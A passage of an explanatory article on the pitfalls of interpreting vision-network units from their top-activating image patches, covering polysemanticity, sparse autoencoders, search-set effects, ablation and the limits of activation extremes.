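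None of the hidden units that Gale and colleagues examined came close to separating one class from all others. In the best case, 8% of a class's photographs ranked above every photograph from the other classes. These tests used only ImageNet's classes, so a unit that reliably detects an orange-and-black pattern could still fail as a butterfly detector. Gale and colleagues suggest that the Monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

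Their method is also a practical check on top patches. Once a viewer has proposed a theme, someone can label a random sample of images for that theme, without seeing the activations, and then calculate both rates. If the theme is rare, a random sample may contain no positive examples, so extra ones need to be added.

### One unit, several unrelated things

The unit that responds to dogs and wheels is polysemantic, meaning it responds strongly to unrelated kinds of input. *NeuroInspect* (2023) describes a real example, a unit in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 that responds to long diagonal lines, groups of round holes, and animal faces.

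A unit's top patches reveal that it is polysemantic only if its different kinds of input activate it about equally strongly. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), an AI model uses each unit's top 20 images and maps of where the unit responds to judge whether it is polysemantic. The top 20 images for the unit in our example would all be dogs, so the model would probably conclude that the unit responds to only one thing.

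A wider selection would correct this. Nguyen and colleagues sort 1,000 images into groups, and for this unit those images would show 50 dogs and 950 wheels. They also tried selections of 25 to 150 images, which did not improve their visualisations. For this unit, a selection of 25 would have included no wheels.

A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature then corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of activations across the layer. For example, a layer with two units could represent three features:

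| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 10 | 0 |
| Wheel | 6 | 8 |
| Mesh | 0 | 10 |

Unit 1 is the unit from the first example. It has no clear meaning by itself, but each of the three directions does.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It converts a layer's activations e into a longer list of feature activations z, then uses z to reconstruct e:

z = ReLU(We + b), reconstruction = Dz

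Each column of D is the direction of one feature. A common version trains W, b and D to minimise

‖e − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the use of many features. A wheel gives the activations (6, 8). The autoencoder could reconstruct them exactly as 6 units of "dog face" and 8 of "mesh", for a total of 14, or as 10 units of a separate "wheel" feature. The second term is smaller with the wheel feature, whose top patches would show wheels.

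### Are sparse features easier to interpret?

This loss doesn't require the features to make sense to people. Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether they do, using three kinds of autoencoder on three vision transformers and three sets of photographs. They divided each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and used an AI model to describe each square in words. They then gave a language model the descriptions and activations for five of a feature's top images, and it generated an explanation of what the feature detects. The language model used this explanation to predict the feature's activations on five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

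| Autoencoder | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.26 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK (keeps a fixed number of features) | 0.08 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit (adds features one at a time) | 0.35 | 0.28–0.43 |

No combination reached 0.5, although every autoencoder's reconstruction accounted for at least 89% of the variance in the activations. A second measure of interpretability was also low for every combination, and the two measures did not correlate.

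Some of the low scores may be due to the method. The language model receives only descriptions of the images, so the scores can't reflect anything the descriptions leave out. The score does depend on the descriptions' content, because shuffling them lowered it to about zero. The language model's scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.62 with scores from 16 people, but this comparison covered only 14 images and two features ("branches" and "water"), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

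These results show that the choice of autoencoder can change the average score fourfold on the same networks and images. If two networks get different kinds of autoencoder, a difference in how readable their features are may come entirely from the autoencoders. The results don't show that raw units are better, because the main comparison includes only autoencoder features.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuronEye* that many sparse features either rarely activate or respond to visually inconsistent patterns, and they filter out unreliable features before labelling the rest. A figure that shows only the remaining features would make the whole set look more orderly than it is. Researchers also usually interpret a sparse feature from its top images, so the problem of sampling only the extremes remains, even if the features are less mixed than the units.

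### A different search set, a different label

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured how often a unit's apparent theme changes with the search set. They used Network Dissection to label 123 units of a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, first with photographs from the ADE20K dataset and then with photographs from Pascal.

For 60 of the units, the two labels were very different. One unit was labelled a "pool table" detector using ADE20K and a "horse" detector using Pascal. Others changed from "washer" to "bicycle" or from "tent" to "bus". Some of the remaining labels differed only in wording, such as "autobus" and "bus".

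The two datasets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the units were polysemantic, with each dataset revealing a different role. Most did not clearly qualify as detectors of both concepts, because the label from one dataset usually scored below Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04 on the other.

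Gale and colleagues found a similar problem when they moved from Network Dissection's images to ImageNet. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" had zero precision for buses, meaning that none of the 60 ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly belonged to a bus class.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a search set that resembles the network's training data, which is sensible if we want to know what the unit does in normal use. We need at least one other set to find out whether a theme holds more generally. Ideally, we would identify the theme in one set and measure its hit rate in the other. Based on these 123 units, about half of the labels might not hold in a second set.

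### Finding a theme in random examples

The viewer can also cause the error. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied this in a language model, using sentences instead of images, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They searched four collections of text for the ten sentences that most activated each neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, one neuron's top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, its top sentences were about historical events, and many began with a date. Across the four collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

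They also included two controls. One used random directions, which mix all the neurons of the layer in random proportions. The other used ten sentences drawn at random. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether the sentences were random:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
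| Random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

At least one person found a pattern in about half of the random sets. If people viewing image patches saw patterns as readily, one viewer might find a theme in six or seven of 20 random rows.

The random directions are a more serious problem for the view that single neurons have a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute their result to the way the model groups similar sentences together. The sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same group, so they will have something in common. Vision networks also give similar images similar activations, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues found consistent top patches for some random mixtures of units. However, random mixtures in their earlier test matched far fewer labelled concepts than single units did. So single units do seem to be special in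 vision networks, but consistent top patches are weak evidence of it.

Both controls are easy to reproduce with images. Rows of random patches show how often viewers find themes by chance, and rows of top patches for random mixtures of units show how many themes come from the layer as a whole.

### Features that always occur together

Covering part of an image can show whether a unit responds to grass or to the sheep standing on it, but not whether it responds to a feather's colour or its texture, because the colour and texture occupy the same pixels.

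Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address this by changing the feature inside the network. They start with the activations h of a vision transformer at one position, where a sparse feature has activation z and direction w. They then calculate

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

The number γ scales the feature, so 0 removes it, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. In the two-unit example, a wheel has h = (6, 8), z = 10 and w = (0.6, 0.8), so γ = 0.5 gives (3, 4). A separate network then turns the altered activations back into an image, and the viewer compares images with more and less of the feature.

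For one feature, the top images showed birds with pale tail feathers. The feature might have represented the tail's colour, the tail's position or the bird's flight. In the altered images, strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that it represented colour.

To test whether such images help in general, Gu and colleagues asked the AI model GPT-5.6-Terra which of two new photographs activated a feature more. The photographs in each pair were similar overall but had very different activations. The test covered four datasets and two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, with 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and transformer. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

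| Evidence given to the model | Birds (NABirds), DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description based on the top images | 62.8% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top images and interventions | 68.2% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| Top images, bottom images and interventions | 74.8% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

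Adding the interventions to the top images raised the average by less than one point, while adding photographs with low activations, which takes less work, raised it by five. When the model already had both kinds of photograph, interventions added about 1.4 points on the three datasets of birds and cars, where the differences are subtle, and had almost no effect on average on ImageNet.

The altered images are not always reliable either. When Gu and colleagues ran them through the network again, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time. It would make sense to check each image this way and discard the failures before showing them to anyone.

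An AI judge produced these numbers for sparse features in transformers. A similar test on raw convolutional units would need a network that can reconstruct images from their activations. People might also benefit more or less from the reconstructions than the AI judge did.

### Does the network use the unit?

A unit can respond selectively to dogs without contributing much to how the network recognises them. Ablation tests this by setting the unit's activation to zero everywhere and measuring how much worse the network performs.

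Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the damage from ablating a unit with its class selectivity,

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and b is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5. A unit that responds only to dogs has a selectivity of 1.

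In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it correlated at 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.43, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ablating highly selective units was no more harmful than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues conclude that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

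They point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as stripes. The distinction may matter because, in a study cited in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), ablating units highly selective for orientation did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

Overall accuracy can also hide what a unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that ablating a single unit can substantially reduce accuracy on a few classes while hardly changing overall accuracy. The affected classes depended more on single units than on random directions. *Selectivity considered harmful* adds that accuracy on other classes may rise and offset the loss, and that the class that loses accuracy is not always the one the unit seemed selective for.

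Measuring how much ablating a unit harms recognition of each class is therefore a useful addition to top patches. If ablating the unit from the first example mainly harmed recognition of cars and bicycles, we would have good reason to look for wheels, even though all its top patches showed dogs.

When removing a unit does little damage, the result is harder to interpret, because other units may do the same job. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related problem in language models, where normally inactive components can take over when researchers disable another component. Its own experiments show that changing activations along arbitrary directions can also mislead researchers about what those directions do. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units, because it tests only the network as trained.

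### Units with the same extremes

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues raise two objections to images synthesised by activation maximisation. The first is that the network may process them differently from photographs. They took images synthesised for the output units of Inception V1 and compared the activations these caused in each earlier layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their similarity scale, 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes.

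Through the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between synthetic images and photographs of the same class was close to 0. In these layers, an image synthesised for "cat" produced activations no more like those for a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The synthetic images and the photographs thus excite the same output unit, but largely through different intermediate units.

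This objection doesn't apply to top patches, because they come from photographs that the network processed normally. The same measurement could still be useful. If the images that activate a unit most strongly produced very different activations in earlier layers from those that activate it moderately, the unit might be responding to the two groups for different reasons.

The second objection is mathematical. Suppose a viewer knows the inputs that give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations. Can the viewer predict its response to anything else? Consider two units that each receive two pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1:

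| Input | Unit A: 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ | Unit B: 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the minimum | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), the maximum | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The units have identical extremes but respond almost oppositely to (1, 0), so a viewer who knows only the extremes can't tell whether the response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For neural networks and several simpler kinds of function, any method of predicting a function's values from its extremes can be wrong by at least half the range for some function with those extremes. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than that, so knowing the extremes does not improve the guarantee. Predictions become reliable only with strong extra knowledge, for instance that the unit's response is a straight-line function of a single input.

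The theorem covers only the exact extremes over all possible inputs, but much the same argument applies to the top nine of 50,000 photographs. If the ninth-highest activation is 9.5, we know that the remaining 49,991 photographs give activations of at most 9.5, but not their actual values. A unit that responds only to dogs can therefore have the same top nine as one that also responds to wheels.

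The theorem is also about the worst case, so although extremes don't guarantee good predictions, they may still be useful for the units that training produces. People shown top images predict some responses better than chance. However, that evidence comes from ordinary networks, and people with access to a network can manipulate its visualisations.

With real patches, researchers can also get around the theorem easily. The viewer in the proof knows only the extremes, but a researcher who has searched 50,000 photographs has already computed the unit's activation on every one. The researcher could plot a histogram of those activations and show a few photographs from each part of it without running the network again. This would distinguish the unit that responds only to dogs from the one that also responds to wheels.
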